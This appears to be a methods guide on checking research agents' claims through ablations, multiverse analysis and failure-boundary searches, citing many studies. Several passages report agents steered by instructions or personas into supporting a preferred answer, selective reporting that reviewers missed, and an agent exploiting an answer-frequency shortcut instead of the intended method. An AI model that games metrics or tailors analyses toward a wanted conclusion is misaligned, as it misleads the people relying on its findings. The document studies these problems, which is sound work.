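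An ablation without retuning shows whether this system relies on the part. To test whether the method needs the part, the evaluator should give every version the same number of tuning runs. The evaluator can save runs by retuning only the versions whose scores drop by more than the smallest useful effect because, apart from noise, retuning can only make a part look less important.

A part may also help only because it uses more compute. The five-minute limit in Karpathy's loop keeps training time equal, but removing a slow part lets the model complete more steps in that time. Fixing the number of steps would instead give the version with the slow part more time. The evaluator should run both comparisons if the choice between them could change the conclusion. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) also recommends reporting overhead beside the main metric,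 because a 3% improvement at ten times the overhead is not a clear win.

### One part at a time or every combination

The usual design, called leave-one-out, starts with the complete method and removes each part in turn. *YouRA* (2026) reports four such tests on a research agent. Every removal lowered the agent's scores, but the study does not rank the parts by importance. Another design starts with the baseline and adds one part at a time.

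Both designs can mislead when parts overlap. Suppose a baseline classifier is 70% accurate, and parts A and B each add 2 points alone but still only 2 points together:

| Parts included | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 70 |
| A only | 72 |
| B only | 72 |
| Both | 72 |

Suppose parts A and B of a method solve the same problem, such as unstable early training. Removing either one alone may not lower the score, even though removing both lowers it by 2 points. An evaluator who tested only the single removals might discard both parts and lose those 2 points. If the parts are added one at a time instead, whichever is added first appears to produce the whole gain.

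With v as the score of each version, the interaction between A and B is

v(both) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither) = 72 − 72 − 72 + 70 = −2.

The negative value means the parts achieve less together than the sum of their separate gains. The Shapley value divides the credit by averaging each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. A contributes 2 points if it is added first and 0 if it is added after B, so its share is (2 + 0)/2 = 1. B also gets 1, and the shares add up to the full gain of 2.

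With two parts, this gives each part its separate gain plus half the interaction, 2 + ½(−2) = 1. Zanolini and Le derive the same half-share differently and show that it is the only royalty based on measured interactions that contributors cannot exploit by splitting up their changes or choosing when to submit them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a similar use of Shapley values to rank the neurons in a network.

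An equal split can hide how the parts work, however. These three cases all give A and B 1 point each:

| How the parts combine | Gain from A alone | Gain from B alone | Gain from both | Loss from removing either one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The parts work independently | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The method needs both | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Someone who wants to simplify the method can safely drop one part only if either part alone is enough to produce the gain. The evaluator should therefore report all four scores along with the shares.

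Leaving some combinations of parts untested can also hide an overlap between their effects. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv et al., 2026) asks agents to audit an invented paper about a method with three parts. The invented paper claims that part A is the most critical, but it reports only six of the eight combinations. Without B, adding A raises accuracy by about 0.18, but both combinations that include B without A are missing. A and B together reach 0.902. If B alone reached 0.90, adding A to B would gain almost nothing.

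### How many runs are enough

Testing every combination of k parts takes 2ᵏ runs per seed, so two parts take 4 runs, four take 16 and ten take 1,024. With five-minute training runs, four parts and ten seeds would take about 13 hours, while ten parts and one seed would take about 85. But every run helps measure the effect of every part. With four parts, for example, each part is present in eight combinations and absent from the other eight.

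Measuring an interaction takes four times as many runs as measuring the difference between two versions with the same precision. If each score has a standard deviation of σ and each version has n runs, the standard error is √2σ/√n for the difference and 2σ/√n for the interaction, which compares four versions. Matching the precision therefore takes twice as many runs per version, and there are twice as many versions to run.

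The evaluator doesn't always need to test every combination. Reading the code may show that two combinations are identical, for example because a filter's width has no effect when the filter is off. With many parts, the evaluator can test the baseline, the complete method, each part alone and each part removed, which takes only 22 runs for ten parts. If a part's gain when added alone differs from the loss when it is removed, it interacts with another part and needs a closer look. Matching values suggest that it doesn't interact but don't prove it, since interactions in opposite directions can cancel out. The evaluator can also put ten parts into three groups, test all eight combinations of groups, and split only the groups that affect the result.

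Testing every combination of parts is still worthwhile when the parts are few and likely to interact. *CAFE* (Lukassen, Weisser et al., 2026) tested all 18 versions of a question-answering system with three retrieval settings, three language models and an optional final step. The final step did nothing, so it served as a check on the analysis, which correctly found no significant effect. Retrieval and model size interacted. Without retrieval, the smallest model averaged 0.36 out of 2 and the largest 1.13, but the gap narrowed when the system supplied documents. Testing the models in only one retrieval setting would have given a misleading estimate of how much size matters.

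### An agent that prunes its own edits

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) builds ablation into a research agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent tunes the training settings of a neural network that steers a spacecraft by imitating an optimal controller. The spacecraft must reach a target in one task and dock without entering a forbidden zone in the other. Lower scores are better in both.

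The system first runs the default settings with several seeds to find their mean score μ₀ and standard deviation σ. It then runs the agent's best settings with fresh seeds, giving a mean of μ_R, and accepts the result only if

μ₀ − μ_R ≥ 2σ

and every fresh run meets the safety requirements.

| | Rendezvous (error in metres) | Docking (combined score) |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings, ten seeds | 4.04 ± 0.26 | 8.45 ± 1.55 |
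| Agent's settings, ten fresh seeds | 0.101 ± 0.007 | 0.38 ± 0.07 |
| Gain as a multiple of σ | 15.0 | 5.2 |
| Edits that mattered individually | 5 of 9 | 2 of 7 |

After accepting a result, the system resets each edited setting to its default while keeping the others. It keeps the edit if the score gets worse by at least σ on one seed. Otherwise it averages two seeds and applies these rules:

| Effect of undoing the edit | Decision |
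|---|---|
| Score changes by less than 0.5σ | Drop the edit |
| Score improves by 0.5σ or more | Drop the edit and flag a possible interaction |
| Score worsens by 0.5σ to σ | Keep the edit |

The system then removes all the rejected edits at once and tests the shorter version on fresh seeds. That version must pass the acceptance rule again and still meet the task's target.

In docking, the only edits that mattered individually were more demonstrations to imitate and more training. A version with just these two edits still beat the default by about 5σ and met every safety requirement. Most of the gain therefore came from extra data and compute, although the agent had also changed the network's size and learning rate.

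In the rendezvous task, four edits each seemed to do nothing, but dropping them all raised the error from 0.101 to 0.192 metres, so the system restored them. Jain and Linares conclude that these edits matter only in combination. The evidence for this is weak because the pruning cutoff is half of σ, and σ comes from the default settings, whose error was about 40 times larger. That puts the cutoff at 0.13 metres, so a single edit could cause the whole increase of 0.091 metres and still be classed as doing nothing. The error under the accepted settings varied by only 0.007 metres between seeds, and a cutoff based on that variation would have been much better.

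Pruning also tests only what the agent changed. In docking, a safety filter was on from the start and the agent left it on, so the system never tested removing it. In a separate random search, every version with the filter off entered the forbidden zone.

### Predicting effects from a few experiments

An agent that understands its method should be able to predict the effect of changes it has not tested. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) test this in *WhatWorkedBench* on 30 datasets, using data-analysis programs with four or six on/off options. They measured every combination in advance, 16 or 64 per task. The agent can read the code and gets the results with all options off and all options on. It can then request a limited number of further results, typically eight for a four-option task, before predicting the result of every combination.

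The score compares the predicted and true effects of switching each option in every setting of the others. With four options there are 4 × 8 = 32 such effects. If E is the average error and A the average size of the true effects, the score is

1 − E/A, or 0 if this is negative.

The benchmark includes many interactions between options. In one document-search task, recording only whether a word appears, instead of how often, improved the result by 0.160 when another option was off but worsened it by 0.084 when that option was on. On 20 of the 30 datasets, at least one option clearly improved the result in some cases and clearly worsened it in others.

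Finding the best combination was much easier than learning what each option does. With eight results, a standard statistical method found the best combination on 15 of 22 datasets, but on 13 of those 15 it misjudged at least one effect by more than 10% of the range of scores. An agent running on DeepSeek Flash found the best combination in seven of 18 attempts but predicted every effect within that margin in only one.

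In a later test on 12 datasets, the Flash agent averaged 0.816, against 0.669 for a statistical model given the same measurements. The agent could also read the code, which probably helped. DeepSeek Pro scored 0.691, about the same as the statistical model given Pro's measurements, partly because one missing submission counted as zero. These results come from one family of models. The measurements also contained no noise, so ordinary ablations are likely to be harder.

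### Ablations that agents plan

Agents can also propose which ablations to run. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) gave models the opening and method sections of 83 papers and compared their proposals with the ablations in the full papers. In another task, models read complete conference submissions and were asked to suggest the missing ablations that reviewers had requested. The best model, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the expected ablations on average across the two tasks. Models were better at proposing parts to remove than parts to replace, and their proposed replacements often only changed a numerical setting.

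Ten doctoral students had an F1 score of 0.66 on a sample of the papers, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. A useful proposal that was not in the paper earned no credit, but this probably made little difference, because in a check of 105 proposals from GPT-5.4, 58 matched the paper and only seven others were valuable. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring plans from 0 to 5 and reserving the top mark for plans better than the original. Newer models may do better on either test.

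*AblateCell* (Xia, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that also runs the ablations. It reproduces a published model of how cells respond to genetic changes, then removes parts, choosing each experiment based on earlier results and how much computing it needs. On three such models, it identified 93.3% of the five parts that experts considered most critical, compared with 53.3% when it chose experiments at random. The experts' consensus is a useful reference, but they could have missed overlapping parts too.

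The choice of metric also affects how important a part seems. In one of the models, removing a component that passes information between related genes raised the mean squared error by 89.7% but lowered the correlation with the true values by only 0.012.

### When the explanation is wrong

A part can matter for a different reason than the one the agent gives. Suppose the agent claims that the new learning-rate schedule works because its slow start steadies early training, and removing the slow start raises the loss. That result fits the claim, but the slow start also lowers the average learning rate, which could be the real cause of the gain.

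The evaluator could separate the two explanations by testing a schedule with the same average rate but an abrupt start, and measuring how much the loss fluctuates early in training. If this schedule lowers the final loss just as much without steadying early training, the agent's explanation is probably wrong, even though the ablation was correct.

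## Vary the defensible choices

A result also depends on choices that are not part of the method, such as which cases to exclude, which variables to control for and which metric to report. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two coding agents the same US health survey data, including blood vitamin D levels and a depression symptom score from 0 to 27. They told agent A to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms and agent B to find no association, and both agents succeeded.

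Agent A reported the change in the score per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (nanomoles per litre, a unit of concentration) and agent B per 1 nmol/L. In the same units, the results are:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score per 10 nmol/L | −0.045 | +0.005 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.068 to −0.023 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

The two results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. B's interval contains A's estimate, so B did not rule out the association that A found. Both analyses also suggest a very small effect, since neither interval extends beyond about a third of a point on the 27-point scale for a difference of 50 nmol/L.

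The analyses were not equally sound, either. The survey samples some groups more heavily than others, and Fa and Culjak told B to ignore the weights that correct for this. An evaluator who judged the options before seeing any results would probably have excluded B's main analysis. A good sensitivity analysis starts by judging the specifications in this way, then runs all those that pass.

### Where the method comes from

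Researchers with no instructions about what to find also disagree. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In a later study, 73 teams examined whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The choices the organizers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation in the results, according to *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026).

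These many-analyst studies take a lot of work. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) cites one in finance that took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years.

Steegen and colleagues described multiverse analysis in 2016. It needs only one analyst, who lists the defensible options for each choice, runs every combination and reports all the results. In 2020, Simonsohn and colleagues added the specification curve, which plots the results from smallest to largest. Doing this by hand is slow, but Gao and Xiao's agents assessed ten published papers at a median cost of $56 per paper.

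### From a list of choices to a curve

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, later applied the method to 324 papers. The papers study natural experiments, which are events such as a change in trading rules that affect some firms and not others for reasons outside the firms' control. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 carried out these steps for each paper:

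1. One agent selects the main estimate, going only by how the paper presents its results. Others rebuild the data and try to reproduce that estimate.
2. An agent lists every choice that could affect the estimate, with the options a careful analyst might take. The median paper has 26 choices and 215 options.
3. A second agent, the choice auditor, rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. An option must fit the claim, be statistically sound and not duplicate another option.
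4. The auditor picks the four to eight choices that seem most consequential and combines their valid and questionable options in every possible way. It fixes each remaining choice at one option and selects a significance test for the whole set.
5. Another agent runs all the combinations, and a different one checks the code.

The auditors rejected 21% of the 69,189 options they rated, often because an option controlled for something the event itself had changed. Limiting the number of choices is necessary because combinations multiply quickly. 26 choices with only two options each would give 67 million specifications. The median paper in the study had 192 specifications.

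Several rules kept the agents from making choices based on the results. The agents that rebuilt the data could not test whether the event was related to any outcome. The auditor had to fix the specifications and the significance test before any agent estimated an alternative. If a reproduction failed, an agent could look for errors but could not search for a specification that came closer to the published number. No agent could read critiques or replications of its paper, or check its own work. These rules cannot stop a model from remembering a paper, and Gao and Xiao think the training data probably included most of the papers.

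A specification curve shows each estimate with its confidence interval, and marks below each estimate show which options produced it. If the marks for one option cluster at one end of the curve, that choice probably drives the result. The evaluator can measure this by comparing how often the claim holds under each option. In one finance paper, the claim held in 100% of specifications with one estimation method, 81% with another and 2% with a third. In 50 of the 306 papers that claimed an effect in a particular direction, the claim held in at least half of the specifications under one option and at most 10% under another option for the same choice.

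Gao and Xiao counted a specification as supporting a claim if the estimate had the published sign and a p-value below 0.10. On average, 68% of a paper's specifications had the published sign, but only 25% supported the claim. Twelve claims held in every specification, and about a quarter held in none.

Part of this weakness may come from the agents' reconstructions. They found the original data or code for only 20 papers and reproduced only 42% of the main estimates. Average support was 41% for claims they reproduced and 14% for the rest. Each paper had only one auditor and one run, so nobody knows how much the figures would change if other agents repeated the work.

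Changing one choice at a time, as researchers often do to check robustness, makes claims look more robust than changing several at once. Among reproduced claims, the paper's own specification supported the claim in 81% of cases, a figure below 100% mainly because the auditors often chose a different significance test. Support fell to 64% with one choice changed and 47% with three or more.

### A match among twelve variants

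The choices can also come from gaps in a paper's description. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, used agents to reproduce a 2022 study of old stars around the centre of the Milky Way. The original study measured the spread of these stars as about 2.70 kiloparsecs, or 8,800 light years. Its description left three choices open:

- which stars to include (three options)
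- whether to leave out the region near the plane of the galaxy (two options)
- whether to correct a known offset in the distance measurements (two options)

These options give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 variants. Wang and colleagues fixed all of them before running any, and did not use the published value to choose them. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, which is 20% below to 31% above the published value. One variant, which corrected the offset and used the whole sky, gave about 2.70 kiloparsecs.

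That match is only weak evidence that the astronomers used this variant. Twelve values spread evenly over the range would be about 0.12 apart, so any published number in that range would be within about 0.06 of one of them.

The twelve variants also do not deserve equal weight. The original paper gave the size of the offset and cited work on it, but the agents did not connect it with the later distance calculation until they saw how much it changed the results. If they had made that connection earlier, a strict screen would probably have removed the six variants that omitted the correction.

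### Why 80% agreement is not an 80% probability

It is tempting to read the share of specifications that support a claim as the probability that the claim is true. To get a probability, the evaluator would need to know how likely each specification is to be the right test of the claim. If that probability is wᵢ for specification i, and pᵢ is the probability that the claim is true given that specification's result, then

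P(claim is true) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_N p_N.

This equals the share of supporting specifications if the right test is on the list, every specification is equally likely to be that test, and each result settles the claim with certainty. Real lists rarely come close to meeting these conditions.

Suppose a claim holds with one outcome measure and fails with another, so its support is 50%. Adding three slight variations of the first measure raises support to four out of five, or 80%, although nobody has learned anything new about the claim.

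All the specifications also use the same data, so a fault in the data can make them agree, much as one defective database entry misled 15 of 16 agents in the search for methane-storing materials. A flawed comparison can do the same. In one of the first ten papers that Gao and Xiao assessed, 91 of 192 specifications supported the claim, but 90 of those 91 also showed an effect before the supposed cause had occurred. Low support can also mislead, because a real effect may lose statistical significance under options that add noise.

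An evaluator can instead test whether the whole curve could have arisen by chance. Another of the ten papers studied a policy that began on a single date, and all 216 specifications showed a positive effect. Gao and Xiao repeated the analysis with 172 false dates, and the median estimate was unusually high for the real date (p = 0.035). But the p-value had been 0.09 before they moved the false dates further from the real one, and another model rejected this kind of test altogether. The test itself therefore involves a debatable choice. Even an undisputed p-value would not be the probability that the claim is true.

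### Agents with a preferred answer

Because agents can run so many specifications, a user can steer them towards a preferred conclusion. Bertran and colleagues measured this in 4,946 runs on three datasets: the red-card data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and US election surveys. They used four older models from the Claude 4.5 and Qwen3 families. For each dataset, every agent had to test the same hypothesis and estimate the same quantity. Only the instructions varied, ranging from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging the agent to search for support.

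The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most encouraging instructions than with the most sceptical ones. A model that audited the complete transcripts passed 3,303 runs. It rejected 57% of the runs with the most encouraging instructions and 21% of the runs with the most sceptical ones. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

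Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found a clearer effect of stated beliefs in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They gave each agent a persona, which was a short paragraph stating a belief about the question, and told it to analyse the data rigorously. The agent fitted 100 specifications over ten rounds and then chose one to report. The study used twenty agents per persona, with two opposing personas for each of four questions, including the one about immigration and the welfare state.

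On that question, agents with opposing personas reported effects that differed by an average of 2.0 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. The gap between human teams with opposing views was 2.8 points. The agents' gap was close to zero in the first round, grew as they saw more results, and widened again when they chose what to report. A gap of 0.8 points appeared even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration data to remove any real relationship. The long search may explain why beliefs mattered more here than in Bertran and colleagues' study, though the models and questions also differed.

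Reviewing the chosen analyses would not have exposed the problem. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160. In 31 of 40 sampled analyses, at least two of three human experts found no major error, although the experts often disagreed with each other. The reviewers saw a summary of each analysis, much like the description in a published paper, but not the 99 specifications the agent had left out.

Miao and colleagues then collected the specifications that agents had tried on the immigration question and added a neutral persona. Of the 4,392 specifications that remained after review, 71% gave a negative effect. The measure of immigration mattered most. Negative results were more likely when a specification counted all immigrants living in a country, and positive results were more likely when it counted new arrivals. Agents with the pro-immigration persona were more likely to count new arrivals,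 so the 71% depends partly on the mix of personas, which is another reason not to read it as a probability.

These specifications also show how unusual a reported result is. Miao and colleagues define its m-value as

m = 2 × min(share of specifications at or below the result, share at or above it).

If 2% of specifications give a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 0.04. Of the human teams' statistically significant results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. The gap could mean that the human teams reported selectively, but about 20% of the human specifications used types of statistical model that the agents never tried, so some human results may look unusual only because the agents tended to analyze data differently.

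### Who decides what counts as a choice

Evaluators disagree about whether to write the list of choices in advance or build it from analyses that people or agents have already done. Balaji and colleagues argue that fixed lists miss too much. Bertran and colleagues used 21 categories to classify the 1,120 decisions in 207 of their red-card analyses, but 33% of the decisions fitted none of the categories.

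ForkSCOPE, the system that Balaji and colleagues built, uses language models to extract each decision from the analysis code and group equivalent ones. The models classify two options as alternatives if one competent analyst could not do both in the same script. The system found 317 choices in 204 of the AI analyses and 19 human ones. Only 17 of these choices both came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and divided the analysts. The choices most closely associated with the final verdict included how to estimate standard errors and what to do with missing skin-tone ratings.

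Working from code matters because the AI-written reports mentioned only about 64% of the decisions. However, repeated runs on identical input produced lists of between about 281 and 317 choices. Most of this variation came from rare choices, and two independent runs agreed on all 40 choices that came up in more than ten analyses.

A list built from agents' work still omits anything the agents never think of. In the pilot for their ten-paper study, Gao and Xiao had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses about trading in a stock-market fund. All 150 fitted a trend line, and none calculated relative changes, the method 58% of human teams had used in a similar study. However, the wording of the instructions may have favoured trend lines.

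Analytical choices also vary with the underlying model. Of 35 agents running on OpenAI models, 34 measured trading volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The typical agent that counted shares found that volume fell 4.6% a year, while the typical agent that counted dollars found that it rose 6.1%.

For the ten papers, one agent listed the choices and another screened the list. Repeating the process with a model from a second company gave the same overall verdict on six papers. On one of the other four, support for the claim rose from 10% to 46% because the second model's list left out a control for a trend that began before the event. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several models. The evaluator should also add choices from published work on the same question, then have someone who knows the field screen the combined list.

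### The choices that matter most in machine learning

When an agent claims that a new method beats an old one, the first choice to vary is how much tuning the old method received. Suppose the methods are learning-rate schedules, and the old schedule's true losses under different settings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6%. The best of 40 settings will then beat the average one by about 2.16 standard deviations, or 1.3%. If the agent tries 40 settings of the new schedule and leaves the old one at an average setting, it could report a gain of 1.3% even though the new schedule is no better. The false gain will be smaller if the old schedule's default settings are already good.

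Miao and colleagues point out that the choice of benchmark can also change the conclusions of AI evaluations. The metric and the choice of which saved model to score matter for similar reasons. For the schedule, the evaluator could vary four choices:

| Choice | Defensible options | Why it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 40, 80 or 160 runs for each schedule | Too little tuning can favour the new schedule |
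| Saved model to score | The last one, or the best one on the text set aside for choosing | Unstable training can produce a good model and then lose it |
| Sealed text | Two separate samples from the dataset | One sample may happen to suit the new schedule |
| Averaging | Over all bytes, or first within each document | Long documents dominate an average over bytes |

Whether to match runs by training time or by training steps would normally be another important choice to vary. Here both give the same comparison because changing the learning rate does not change how long a step takes. Larger models do not belong on the list because they fall outside the claim's scope.

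The four choices give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 specifications, but only the tuning options need new training. The evaluator can test the others by rescoring the saved models. With 24 pairs of five-minute runs for each tuning option, training takes 12 hours, and tuning both schedules takes about another 27. Using the same seeds throughout makes it less likely that chance differences will be mistaken for effects of the choices.

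Suppose the new schedule lowers the loss by 1.3% after 40 tuning runs, 1.1% after 80 and 0.4% after 160, and the other choices make no difference (invented numbers). The reduction exceeds the smallest useful effect of 0.9% in 16 of the 24 specifications. More usefully, the curve shows that the advantage shrinks as both schedules receive more tuning. The new schedule may save a developer some tuning, but the agent should not claim that it substantially lowers the loss once both schedules are well tuned.

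## Find where the claim stops holding

A search for failure boundaries changes the conditions a claim is about, such as model size, amount of data, subject matter, noise or computing budget, until the claim fails. A sensitivity analysis instead changes how the evaluator examines the claim. For example, training a model ten times larger is a boundary search, while averaging the schedule's loss over documents instead of bytes is a sensitivity analysis.

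If a claim fails outside the scope set before the run, the failure does not refute it, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the method there. The testing tool from He and colleagues reports such a failure as a "documented boundary" if the claim explicitly excludes the case and as an over-claim if it does not. A boundary search measures how far a finding extends, while trying the finding on one other model, as MechEvalAgent does, gives a single yes or no.

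### Choosing what to change

An evaluator can use the claimed mechanism to predict where a method should fail. If the new schedule works because its slow start steadies early training, its advantage should shrink in models that train steadily anyway. The evaluator can test this by varying factors that affect stability, such as the batch size or the number of layers. If the advantage stays the same, the method works more widely than expected, but the explanation is in doubt.

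The intended use suggests other dimensions to test. Someone who plans to train larger models needs results from larger models. For claims about language models, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) uses three kinds of test: new scenarios from the same benchmark, a new domain, and a new format, such as moving from plain text to an agent that uses tools.

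Changing one condition at a time helps show where a claim stops holding. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent ran about 100 experiments on the design of an image-recognition network. Mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images, hurt a model with 5.8 million parameters on the CIFAR-10 dataset but added 0.77 points to one with 22 million parameters on CIFAR-100. The agent did not flag the change of scale. Because the dataset and the model size changed together, the results don't show which change reversed the effect. Testing the small model on CIFAR-100 and the large one on CIFAR-10 would separate the two.

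### Grid, bisection or adversarial search

| Method | Best suited to | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse grid | Two or three dimensions that may interact | Four values in each of three dimensions already make 64 settings | Failures between the grid points |
| Bisection | One dimension along which the gain steadily falls | Many repeats near the boundary | A second region of failure |
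| Adversarial search | Many dimensions, or conditions that are hard to list | No natural stopping point | Other kinds of failure, once it has found one |

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers, which are rules for updating a model's weights during training, with AdamW, the usual choice. It tested them across a grid of model sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, and amounts of training data, from one to eight times the standard amount for each size. The fastest optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast in the largest. Muon led when data were limited, but Kron and Soap overtook it at eight times the standard amount, a change that an evaluator who varied only model size would have missed.

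The advantage over AdamW never reached zero, but it did fall below the 20% speedup that a developer might need to justify switching. The search should therefore target the point where the gain drops below the smallest useful effect.

As with ablations, each new setting needs its own tuning. Wen, Hall and colleagues retuned every optimizer in six settings, with models of up to 0.5 billion parameters, then extrapolated the best hyperparameters to the largest models they tested.

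### A bisection from 10,000 to 160,000 examples

Suppose a new training method raises a classifier's accuracy by 1.0 point with 10,000 training examples and makes no difference with 160,000 (invented numbers). Doubling the data tends to matter more than adding a fixed amount, so the evaluator should test the geometric midpoint:

√(10,000 × 160,000) = 40,000.

If the gain persists there, the next test is at √(40,000 × 160,000), or about 80,000.

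Each repeat trains a classifier with and without the new method from the same seed, and the difference in accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of g at the 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.6²/g² + 2

repeats. The added 2 allows for estimating the noise from the same runs. The true gain is unknown beforehand, so the plan has to assume one. Here the gain falls by 0.25 points each time the data double.

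| Training examples | Assumed gain (points) | Repeats needed | Chance that a single repeat shows no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 5 | 5% |
| 40,000 | 0.5 | 14 | 20% |
| 80,000 | 0.25 | 48 | 34% |
| 113,000 | 0.125 | 183 | 42% |

Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of repeats needed to detect it, and training on more data also takes longer. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, the step at 113,000 examples would use more computing than all the earlier steps, even if those included another 48 repeats at 160,000. Most evaluators would stop before that step and report that the gain disappears between 80,000 and 160,000 examples.

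The ends of that interval are uncertain too. An average of zero over 48 repeats at 160,000 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.17 to 0.17 points, so there may still be a small gain. At 80,000, a confidence interval that includes zero would not settle whether there is a gain, because 48 repeats fail to detect a gain of 0.25 points one time in five.

Ordinary bisection never returns to the half it has discarded, so one wrong answer can make it miss the boundary. *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* (Frazier, Henderson and Waeber, 2016) describes a method that avoids this by keeping a probability for every possible position of the boundary. The method tests at the median and repeats the test until it is clear enough which side the boundary is on. If that answer is right with probability p, the method multiplies the probabilities on the indicated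 side by 2p and those on the other side by 2(1 − p).

If p is 0.9 and the boundary is initially equally likely to fall within each doubling of the data, a positive result at 40,000 leaves a 10% chance that the boundary is below 40,000. The new median is about 74,000, slightly lower than the midpoint in ordinary bisection. Later tests can correct an early mistake, and the final probabilities give an interval for the boundary.

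### A false boundary in a click-learning study

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, withdrew a boundary they had reported in an earlier draft. They were training an agent that operates websites from screenshots. On a copy of a job site, the agent failed to click the filter for remote jobs because it treated the filter as already on. Four attempts at further training produced no correct clicks in 14 tries, and they concluded in the draft that training could not fix the problem.

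They then repeated one of the training methods with five seeds and tested the results on screens from new sessions. The agent clicked correctly on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the screens, a mean of 53%, compared with 5% before training. The earlier result of 0 out of 14 came from a single run and falls at the bottom of this range.

Fourteen failures look convincing only if the tries are independent. With a 53% chance of success on each independent try, 14 failures in a row would happen about one time in 39,000. But tries that use the same trained model tend to succeed or fail together, so they are weak evidence of what another training run would produce.

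The scores from ten training runs fell into two clusters, around 0.09 and 0.80, with three below 0.10. If 30% of runs fail like this, two runs will both fail 9% of the time and three will all fail 2.7% of the time. An evaluator should therefore want at least three independent failures before reporting a boundary in a case like this.

Changing only the seed may not make the runs independent. On this task, differences between batches of training data caused 48% of the variance, while the seed caused at most 10%. When Sahu and Pandey drew all their training sets from one batch, none of 24 runs scored below 0.10, so the failures did not show up.

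The study also reports a better-explained limit. Training the agent to take one missing action helped it finish a whole task only when that action was the sole obstacle. On a copy of LinkedIn, where the agent had been leaving out a note, it completed 0 of 15 attempts before training and 8 of 20 after. On a copy of Shopify, where the form had several fields and the training fixed only one, it completed none of five attempts either before or after. Five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%, so the Shopify result depends more on the explanation than on the count.

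### How agents' methods transferred

Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers tested methods well outside the setting where agents had found them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The measure was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (score with weak supervision − weak model's score) / (score with true labels − weak model's score).

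All the scores come from the same held-out test set, so a PGR of 1 means weak supervision worked as well as true labels. The agents used a strong model with 4 billion parameters to develop their methods for predicting which of two chat replies people prefer. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, while two researchers who spent seven days tuning earlier methods reached 0.23.

The team then applied two of the methods to judging answers in mathematics and code, changing only their settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much weaker on code, so an evaluator who knew how the method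 worked could have known where to look for the failure.

Transfer to a larger model was less successful. With Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, one method gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, so the 0.97 method may never have been tested this way. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that their simple way of extracting the model's preferences was at fault, but the model, the data and the training system also changed together, so the result doesn't show where the claim stops holding.

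Some methods passed tests on unfamiliar data for the wrong reason. In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the weak model. Methods that used such patterns also did well on the harder problems set aside to test generalization, presumably because the same patterns occurred there. Testing under new conditions reveals a shortcut only if the pattern it depends on no longer holds.

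The later study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner had better results. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train models out of ten faults, such as deception and flattery. For every fault, the leading method helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the method chosen for further testing still helped in a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, and they scored zero if any benchmark failed to improve. When they optimized only one benchmark, the gains did not generalize. No method failed in the larger models, so the study does not show at what size the methods stop working.

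Karpathy's training loop is another success of this kind. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent found 20 improvements in 700 experiments on a small model, and that together they sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. Since the 11% is for all 20 combined, some of them may not have helped on the larger model.

### Where a method fails and how often

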